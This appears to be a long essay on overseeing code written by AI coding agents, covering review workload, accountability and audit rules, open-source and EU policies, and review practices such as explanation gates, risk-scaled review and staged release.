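A developer who relies heavily on agents can produce 10,000 to 20,000 lines of code a week. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Claude Code had written all the code he merged in the previous 30 days. He had added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, which is about 9,300 lines added a week, or 18,200 counting both. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes began with three engineers and produced a million lines in five months, which would have been about 15,000 per engineer each week if the team had stayed that size.

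At 400 lines an hour, reading 10,000 lines takes 25 hours and reading 20,000 takes 50. Over a five-day week, that is five to ten one-hour sittings a day. Monperrus puts review at 10% to 15% of working hours at large organisations, which is four to six hours in a 40-hour week, enough to read 1,600 to 2,400 lines. Houck cites research in which developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review.

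Even at 1,000 lines an hour, reviewing the same code would take 10 to 20 hours, and the Cisco study concluded that anyone going faster than that probably wasn't looking at the code at all. AI tools might speed up reviews, but so far the results are mixed. In an earlier survey, reported in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% of respondents said reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they saved time and 47% saw no change.

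Many developers produce far less code than Cherny. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, and the median pull request was 61 lines long. If every pull request were that size, reading one developer's output would take only about an hour and a half a week. The actual time is probably longer, because a few very large changes can contain much of the code. Some teams could still read everything if they made time.

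### Too much code or too little skill

A reviewer as good as the agent would still need 25 to 50 hours, because the reading-time guideline came from professional programmers reading other professionals' code. The findings from Meta and from He and colleagues' company are also mainly about volume. Both companies had more changes than their reviewers could examine closely, and replacing them with better programmers would help only if the new reviewers also read much faster.

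Some findings may reflect a skill gap. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees struggled with unfamiliar code. But a reviewer in a hurry would have the same trouble. Other findings suggest that reviewers lack information. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the system's design and what it might break. A skilled engineer who has just joined the company could lack that context too.

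None of these studies measured the skill gap either, so they can't show how much it contributes. A company with records like those He and colleagues used could look at weeks when a reviewer had little code to review. If she still approved far more code without comment outside her specialty than within it, lack of time would be a poor explanation.

The shop owner would have more trouble understanding the code than getting through it. If her ordering site had 6,000 lines, she could read them in 15 hours at the guideline's pace, perhaps over a few weekends, but she still wouldn't know whether one customer could read another's orders.

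## Who answers for code that its approver could not judge

When an agent's code does harm, the people affected want someone to explain what happened, put it right and pay for the damage. A company can usually name the person who approved the change. Some engineers think that is enough. They argue that accountability never depended on who wrote the code, only on someone signing for it, keeping the evidence and bearing the consequences. Critics reply that a person who approves code she can't judge takes the blame for something she didn't control.

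### What auditors look for

In *Someone still has to sign it*, Randall defends the signature by looking at what security auditors ask for. Many companies that sell software to other businesses have to pass audits against SOC 2, an American framework, or ISO 27001, an international standard. The SOC 2 criterion for software changes covers how a company authorises, designs, tests, approves and introduces them, but not who writes the code.

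An auditor picks a sample of past changes and asks for the evidence on each. For a change to a refund page, the company would show the ticket that requested it, the record of who approved it, the test results, and the access settings that stop the author of a change from also releasing it, a safeguard auditors call separation of duties. Randall reads the standards as requiring one named person on the change and another on the approval. On that reading, an agent could have written every line, but the company would be in trouble if the agent had submitted the change through a shared account with no one answerable for it.

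But nobody has to sign every change separately. Many teams use Dependabot, a tool that updates the outside packages a program uses, and let its updates merge automatically once the tests pass. Somebody set a configuration file to let this kind of change in unread, and Randall treats that decision as the act someone is accountable for. A team that lets Copilot approve changes to certain files could make a similar argument.

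After a leak, records like these let the company find out which change caused it, who approved it and what the tests covered. But an approval doesn't prove that anyone read the code, and Randall calls this the weakest point in the argument. If people sign without reading, the company still passes its audit but loses the protection of review. Randall also wonders whether approval worked for forty years partly because approvers had written enough of the surrounding code to notice when something was wrong, an idea close to Naur's view.

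Safety standards for aircraft software, medical devices and cars already require more than an approval. Companies must trace each requirement through the code to its tests, with named engineers responsible at each step.

Randall also expects that approval will usually fall to whoever is least able to refuse the job, because an approver takes the blame if a change fails and gains nothing if it works. Randall offers no data on this, but the incentive is easy to see. No maker of these agents will pay for the damage that faulty code causes, though several of the big ones will defend customers, within limits, against claims that generated code copied someone else's work. The damage is much harder to estimate than a copying claim because it depends on the customer's business.

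### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, although she had limited control over it. The same can happen to the person who signs off on code. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

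One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had been relying on it suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They made serious mistakes, but an account that covers only their mistakes leaves out the designers and managers who put them in a position much like the one Bainbridge described.

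People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this is unfair when the machine learns, because nobody can predict, even in principle, how it will behave. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

Elish worries that the wrong person gets the blame, and Matthias that nobody deserves it. Both could be true of the same accident. If nobody is clearly at fault and the public wants a culprit, an organisation may blame the person who approved the code.

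Matthias's argument applies only partly to coding agents. A supervisor can't predict what code an agent will write, but the code stays the same until someone changes it, and a competent person can read and test it before release. If the ordering site has a faulty access rule, a security engineer could find it on the day the shop owner publishes. The gap exists because nobody with the skill checked the code, and people can address that. The gap would be harder to close if agents changed a live system without waiting for approval, or if their code became too complicated for anyone to understand in a reasonable time.

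A company can owe victims an explanation and compensation even if nobody there did anything wrong. For example, some laws make manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products without proof of negligence.

### A leak from the ordering site

Suppose a customer of the ordering site discovers that he can download every customer's name, address and orders. The platform's basic scan reported no problem because the database had an access rule, but that rule let any signed-in customer read every record. The platform also offered a more advanced check, but the shop owner never ran it.

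She could not have recognised the faulty rule, but she could have known that the advanced check existed and hadn't run, and that the platform's terms made her responsible for security. She could also have hired a specialist or stored less about her customers. Her share of the blame depends on details that her signature doesn't record. If she had ignored a critical warning to open before Christmas, her customers could fairly blame her. If she had run every check and paid for a review, blaming her for the rule would make her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

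If she managed the shop for a chain instead of owning it, her employer would also have to explain its own decisions. It would have known that she had no training in security, because it chose her for the job. It could have given her a budget for a specialist, required a second approval or kept customer records out of anything she built alone. If it did none of this and then disciplined her for the leak, it would be punishing her for its own decision.

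The platform probably knew most about the danger. Its engineers wouldn't have known about this particular rule, but they could see how often such rules go wrong across thousands of sites, and they knew what the basic scan missed. They could have run the advanced check before every publication, or started each new site with rules that let customers read only their own records. Either measure would have protected every shop on the platform. But the platform couldn't have settled questions about how the owner runs her business.

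The agent's maker could have measured how often its model writes faulty access rules, trained the model to do better and told platforms about the weaknesses that remained. It had no way to check one shop's site unless the platform asked it to.

The tracing condition requires at least one person to both understand the code and be responsible for it. The shop owner accepted responsibility for code she didn't understand, and the platform's engineers, who may have understood it, weren't responsible for it, so neither meets the condition. Her signature can't change that. A contract could, if the platform agreed to answer for the access rules its agent writes while she answered for her refund policy, the data she collects and any warnings she overrides. A specialist who reviewed the rules and signed off on them in her own name would also meet the condition.

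### What open-source projects ask of submitters

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to decide what a contributor's signature means. The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, published its rules on AI-written code in early 2026. Its document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. A person must sign instead, and must review all the generated code, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI assistant may prepare a bug report or a fix, but must never send anything itself.

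In addition to the signature, a companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires submitters to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, they should not submit it. Maintainers, who look after parts of the kernel, may reject such work without a detailed review. They may also ask a submitter to explain further until they are satisfied that he knows how the code works.

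LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a similar policy after a rise during 2025 in what *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls "nuisance contributions". The policy was still under review in mid-January 2026. Under LLVM's current rules, contributors must read all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable. The rules also ban agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and the use of AI to fix easy issues set aside for newcomers to learn from.

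Both projects therefore require a contributor to sign off on the code and to understand it. Neither would accept the shop owner's access rules for the ordering site, however good they were, because she couldn't defend them. Accountability in these projects is still limited. A contributor has to explain his code and may lose the maintainers' trust if it is bad, but he doesn't normally pay for the damage a bug causes, because the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty.

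The two projects now differ on disclosure. LLVM asks contributors to label work that contains a lot of generated content. Linux used to ask for an "Assisted-by" tag, but Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that maintainers decided to drop it at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried the tag, although developers were thought to use AI far more widely. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, argued in the same debate that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

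LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether an AI wrote the code. It also quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but in its cover letter rather than in the permanent changelog. The objection has some force for anyone comparing defects in AI-written and human-written code, although a tag that most people left off would have been a poor guide. It is weaker as a point about accountability, since the person who signed is responsible either way.

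That same month, Torvalds himself posted ten patches to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in time, and Torvalds handed the work to a developer who had already tackled the same problem. People make such mistakes without AI too, but few understand the kernel better than Torvalds, and he still needed other experts to find the fault in code he had signed.

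### Who pays when submitters cannot explain their changes

Suppose a stranger sends a project a 300-line change, and the reviewer asks why the code tries a failed connection three times. The submitter doesn't know, so he passes the question to his agent and pastes back the reply. The reviewer now has to check that the reply is true and that the code is right. The LLVM project calls a change like this an "extractive contribution" if reviewing it takes more of the project's effort than the change is worth.

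*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. 78% said they had more pull requests to review since these became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that falls to reviewers when a change comes without reasons, adequate testing or anyone to maintain it. Even correct code can carry this debt, because the reviewer has to establish that it is correct.

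The respondents wanted changes to have a limited scope, reasons that fitted the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. They did not reject changes simply because an AI had written them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Unclear ownership would make 29% pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 15% for human-written code. If they still had doubts at the end of the review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one.

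These answers are reviewers' own accounts of what they do. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with AI-written code and still miss mistakes in complex code.

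Honest newcomers may suffer too. A reviewer can't easily tell a beginner who has studied her agent's code from one who hasn't opened it, because an agent can now produce in minutes the clear description and tests that used to be evidence of effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 projects which estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Respondents said they would look at how a newcomer behaved during the review as well as at her profile. This is fairer to beginners but takes more of the reviewer's time.

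When a reviewer does all the work of understanding a change and then merges it, she becomes the only person who can explain it. The reviewer is now mostly accountable for the code, even though the submitter's name is on it. The shop owner has no such reviewer, so her customers bear the consequences of whatever she couldn't check.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to settling the dispute in the critics' favour, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence,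 training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These articles cover high-risk systems, not coding agents as such. These systems include AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that builds an ordering site is not high-risk. If an agent wrote an AI system for ranking job applicants, Article 14 would apply to the finished system and to how people oversee its rankings, but it would not directly require anyone to understand the agent's code. Article 26 is still a useful standard for judging the shop owner's position, since she has the authority but not the competence.

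As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company can find the date that applies to it in the Act's latest consolidated text.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers much more software. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer may be whoever developed the product or whoever sells it under their own name, so a company that sells an app under its own name is still liable for harm caused by its defects if an agent wrote it. The company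 can't exclude this liability in its terms of service. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive would probably not help the ordering site's customers much. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, but a leak copies data without destroying it. Customers in the EU would rely instead on the General Data Protection Regulation, which makes the shop responsible for protecting their personal data because the shop decides why and how to use it. A platform that stores the records for the shop also has security duties and may have to share the cost, but customers will probably complain to the shop's owner first.

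Where the directive does apply, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose it. The tickets, approvals and test results that Randall's auditors ask for could then determine the outcome of the case.

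## Review practices that could keep approval meaningful

An approval is worth having only if the reviewer could have found a good reason to refuse. Engineers and researchers have proposed several practices to make that possible. Researchers have tested two in randomised trials with people: making programmers explain code before they use it, and showing them a map of the codebase. Meta has field data on a third practice, scaling review to risk. The case for the rest comes from simulation, experience or argument.

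### Reviewing the plan first

Review usually starts when the code is finished. In *Why the Traditional Code Review Model Is Under Strain*, code review specialist Michaela Greiler explains that a colleague who had no part in the work then has to reconstruct the decisions behind a large change, and may take very long or approve it superficially. Greiler's alternative, *SCOPE* (Staged Change Oversight with Proportionate Escalation), begins before any code exists.

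In the first stage, the team discusses the request, the specification or the agent's plan. It considers how much harm the change could do and how many colleagues need to understand it, then decides how closely to review it. The team writes this decision in an oversight record, which it can revise later. Up to three more stages follow. In agent review, models and conventional tools inspect the code. In developer review, the person who directed the agent examines its work. In independent review, other team members challenge the change without simply repeating the earlier checks.

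A new colour for the checkout button might need only the first two stages. Letting a café pay in instalments would probably need all four, because money is at stake and the refund page is designed for one payment per order. Someone who remembers this can point it out in the first stage, when one sentence is enough to fix the plan.

Early review gives people epistemic access to the reasons for a change, and causal power while changing course is still easy. They seem willing to use that power, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands. But early review delays the start of work, and the code can still be faulty when the plan is sound. Greiler has tried SCOPE with several teams, which thought two or three stages would be enough for many changes. This suggests the workload may be manageable, but it doesn't show how many faults the teams caught.

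Osmani describes a more extreme case in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. He writes detailed plans and runs 20 to 30 agents at once, and an automated gate checks their work before it merges. Osmani warns that this would be reckless for a team with an old system and many users. Chen's plans presumably draw on years of reading code.

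A supervisor who can't program can still review the parts of a plan that concern her business. She can also write down requirements that she couldn't check by using the software. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) argues that companies need a stronger test than whether code behaves well when someone tries it. A competent reviewer can check the code against her written requirements, but writing them doesn't enable her to do that herself.

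### Explaining a change before merging it

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an "Explanation Gate" on 78 novice programmers. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used it with the gate.

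The gate blocked AI-written code until the user explained why it worked. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5, and the user needed at least 3 to pass. A user who only restated what the code did would fail, receive a few guiding questions and have to try again. Users needed 2.4 attempts on average.

Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away and sabotaged each application so that it no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment. A course would appear on the screen and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

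| Group | Average building time | Average score for the finished application | Failed to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 min | 65% | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| AI without the gate | 48 min | 92% | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| AI with the gate | 65 min | 89% | 10 of 26 (38%) |

These counts confirm the headline result that failures fell from 77% to 39% (38.5% before rounding), with about 16 extra minutes of work. With only 26 people in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 12 and 59 percentage points.

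A more serious doubt is whether the gate taught participants much about their program beyond where to look for the planted fault. Its questions always covered how the code handled "state updates", meaning how the application keeps track of changes such as a new enrolment, and the fault was in that code. Participants also knew the symptom, so the trial measured whether they could repair the fault, not whether they would have noticed it.

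The gate probably also helps with self-control, because it interrupts people when they would otherwise click through. One participant said, "I was going to just click 'Apply' and move on." But 72% of the gate group found it annoying at first, and a developer facing a deadline could copy an explanation from another model. The gate also does little to ensure that the code fits the developer's intentions.

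*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student who set a similar rule without software to enforce it. The student rewrote AI code and made sure to understand it before using it. Rewriting the code this way is harder to fake but takes longer.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a similar rule for research papers. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference adopted the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

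The rule puts most of the work on authors. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so at 25 minutes each the videos would last about 690 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch them. The committee calls its policies experiments, and authors won't hear its decisions until February 2027. A software project could also ask for a short recording with any large change, which would fit the Linux and LLVM rules that contributors must be able to defend their code. A good explanation wouldn't prove that the code is correct, though.

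The novices in Sankaranarayanan's trial could at least write a loop and define a function. The shop owner would probably fail a gate that really tested whether she understood her access rules. Failing would be useful because she would learn before publishing that she needed help.

### Smaller changes

A reviewer can read a 60-line change more closely than a 3,000-line one, so Osmani recommends instructing agents to make small changes. Osmani also recommends refusing to review any change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose and evidence that someone ran the code.

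Agents may do better on small jobs too. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) tested whether AI coding tools kept code easy to maintain. The tools passed 53.5% of the smallest cases but only 20.6% of those with several steps. This is weak support for splitting up a job, because the longer cases may have been harder for other reasons, and current agents are better than those available in March.

Splitting changes also has drawbacks. Greiler points out that a stream of small changes can create its own queue and keep interrupting people. Fifty changes of 60 lines still add up to 3,000 lines, and a reviewer who looks at them one at a time may miss a fault in how they fit together.

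Someone who can't read code gains less from small changes, but if she tries the site after each one, she will have a good idea of which request broke it.

### Review scaled to risk

Teams can also save their attention for the changes that could do the most harm. Osmani would give a settings change an automatic check and a glance. A change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person who owns that system.

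Adams and colleagues describe RADAR, Meta's system for doing this sorting automatically. A model ranks each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, a change written by a person qualifies for automated review only if it ranks among the safest 5%. For changes from Meta's AI coding tool, the limit is the safest 20%, or 50% for approved kinds of task. Each kind of task must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. An AI reviewer must then rate every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Engineers can pause the automation for any use that causes trouble.

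Even a good risk score misses some dangerous changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If ten changes in 10,000 cause incidents, six would be among the 1,000 flagged changes and four among the 9,000 unflagged ones, so the unflagged changes still need tests and a way to undo them.

Amazon has selected changes for extra review based on the system they affect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, reports that for 90 days the company put changes to about 335 critical systems through two-person review. The press also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denied this and said none of the incidents behind the reports involved AI-written code. Neither account shows whether the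 extra review reduced outages.

Deciding which changes need expert review takes skill. The shop owner might ask for a page where couriers can look up deliveries, and she may not realise that it exposes her customers' records. It would be safer for a specialist to decide in advance that any change to access rules, logins or payments needs expert review, and for the platform to enforce that decision.

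### Interfaces that support oversight

*Vibe-GUIDE* adds a map of the project to a chat with a coding agent. The map divides the project into at most eight parts with plain-language names, shows how they work together, and highlights the parts the agent has just changed. Chou and colleagues gave 16 developers three tasks that built on one another, randomly assigning eight to use chat with the map and eight to use chat alone.

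The map made little difference to how well people understood the features they had built, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. Map users did better on questions about how components relate (7.5 against 4.0 out of 18) and worse on exact code locations (0.5 against 2.0 out of 5), though both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the trade would be a good one, because a developer can search for a code location but has to work out how components relate.

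The clearest difference was in speed. Chat users took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, whereas map users hardly slowed down. Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The map may improve epistemic access, but all eight of its users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

All the participants had programming training or software jobs. A map might still show the shop owner that her receipts page draws on customer records, which could prompt her to ask who can open a receipt. But a language model draws the map, so it may be inaccurate, and even an accurate map shows only where a rule applies, not whether the rule is right.

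*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses self-control by changing how often an agent interrupts the developer. The agent asks less often after the developer has approved several similar changes, and more often after refusals. The developer can also set fixed limits, such as never editing the live site's settings, and the software enforces these limits whatever the model proposes.

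Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 engineers, 11 of whom wanted check-ins at key milestones, and then tested Hedwig in a simulation with invented developers. Nobody has tested it in a user study. For a cautious developer, Hedwig checked in about all four changes that a model had labeled as needing approval, plus two that didn't need it. Claude Code, given the developer's preferences in writing, checked in about two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code never did. The simulation covered only 11 actions and ran once per condition.

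Learning from approvals is risky if the approvals mean little. A supervisor who accepts everything because she can't judge it would teach Hedwig to ask her less. The fixed limits don't have this weakness, so they would probably help the shop owner most.

### An independent expert

If the supervisor can't judge part of the code, someone else can judge it for her. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners but still missed many. Nobody in that experiment was reviewing software for a person who couldn't program.

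A narrow assignment shortens the review. If only 200 of the ordering site's 6,000 lines control access to records, a security specialist could read those lines in half an hour at the guideline pace. She would need more time to learn who should have access to which records and to run her own tests, but the review might still fit into a day.

The specialist must also be able to stop the release, which she can't do if the shop owner can publish over her objections. She should be paid the same whatever she concludes, so that she has no financial reason to pass the site. Her approval covers only the code she saw. An agent could rewrite the access rules the following week, so the platform should block any edit to those rules until a specialist has reviewed it.

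### Release and reversal

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company that doesn't rely on approval alone. Its engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. After tests and review, a change goes through a canary release, in which a small share of users or machines gets it first while engineers watch for trouble. The company used to ban all changes during its busiest sales periods, but now weighs their risks instead.

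With staged release, people can still stop a change after it has reached its first users and before it reaches everyone. This works for supervisors who can't read code, provided the fault has visible effects. If a fault spoils one order in a hundred, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 orders will be bad. A small shop might take weeks to receive 100 orders.

The person responsible should also keep control of publishing, so that an agent can't release its own work, and should test whether a release can be undone. The shop owner could restore last week's version on a private copy of the site and check that this week's orders are still there. But restoring old code won't bring back money the site has already refunded. Companies have used staged release and rollback for years, but usually alongside tests and review, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

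### Writing some code by hand

Regular practice writing code could preserve the skill developers need to understand the code they approve. Claude Code has a Learning mode, described in *Vibe Coding*, that leaves small but important pieces for the developer to write. Writing them uses up some of the time the agent saves.

In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 18 of the 26 people who wrote everything by hand repaired their applications, compared with 16 of the 26 who used AI with the gate. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the gate group built better applications in less time. Explaining code may therefore bring much of the benefit of writing it, at least over two hours. No one knows how much practice a professional needs to keep her skill over several years. The shop owner has no such skill to preserve, and a few hours of coding a week would do little to make her site safer any time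 soon.

### The refund rule and the records rule

Suppose the shop owner wants her site to follow two rules: customers who return something get back what they paid for it, and no customer can read another's records.

The shop owner starts on refunds with an example. A customer buys two $20 mugs with a 10% discount code, pays $36 and returns one mug, so the refund should be $18. In its plan, the agent then raises a harder case, a code that takes $10 off orders over $30. The customer pays $30 for two mugs and returns one. The refund could be $15, which is half the price paid, or $10, because one mug alone would have cost $20. Only the owner can decide this, and she chooses $15.

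She has the agent turn both examples into tests and uses fault seeding to check whether the tests work. She then places the orders herself on a private copy. Every Friday after release, she compares the payment company's list of refunds with her own record of returns. If the code mishandles an unusual order, she will see how much went wrong and can usually fix it.

Those practices are enough for the refund rule, even though she hasn't read any code. She knows the right answer, she can see what the site does, and a mistake costs her a limited amount of money.

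She can confidently approve the plan for the records rule because it states exactly what she wants, but she can't tell whether the code carries it out. A faulty access rule may lack only one condition, that the order belongs to the person requesting it, so making the change smaller doesn't help her. If she had to explain the rule to pass an explanation gate, she might say that only signed-in customers can read orders, which would be true even of a rule that lets every customer read everyone's orders.

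A staged release wouldn't help much either. The first customers would see only their own orders on the site's pages, so they would have nothing to complain about. If one of them did find the fault, restoring the old version wouldn't retrieve the addresses he had copied. AI reviewers might catch the fault, but if they reported no problems, she couldn't tell whether they were right.

She therefore needs an outside judge or a strong automatic guarantee. A security specialist could create two test customers, sign in as one and try to fetch the other's orders directly from the database. The specialist would then read the database's access rules, because they also cover requests the test didn't try.

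A platform could guarantee that customers can read only their own records unless a specialist approves an exception. It would have to enforce this rule on every route to the data, including emailed receipt links, and give the agent no way to turn it off. Building this takes experts too, but they can do the work once for thousands of shops.

If the shop owner can get neither, she can still limit what a faulty rule would expose. She could replace customer accounts and order histories with guest checkout, and delete addresses once she no longer needs them for deliveries, returns or legal records.
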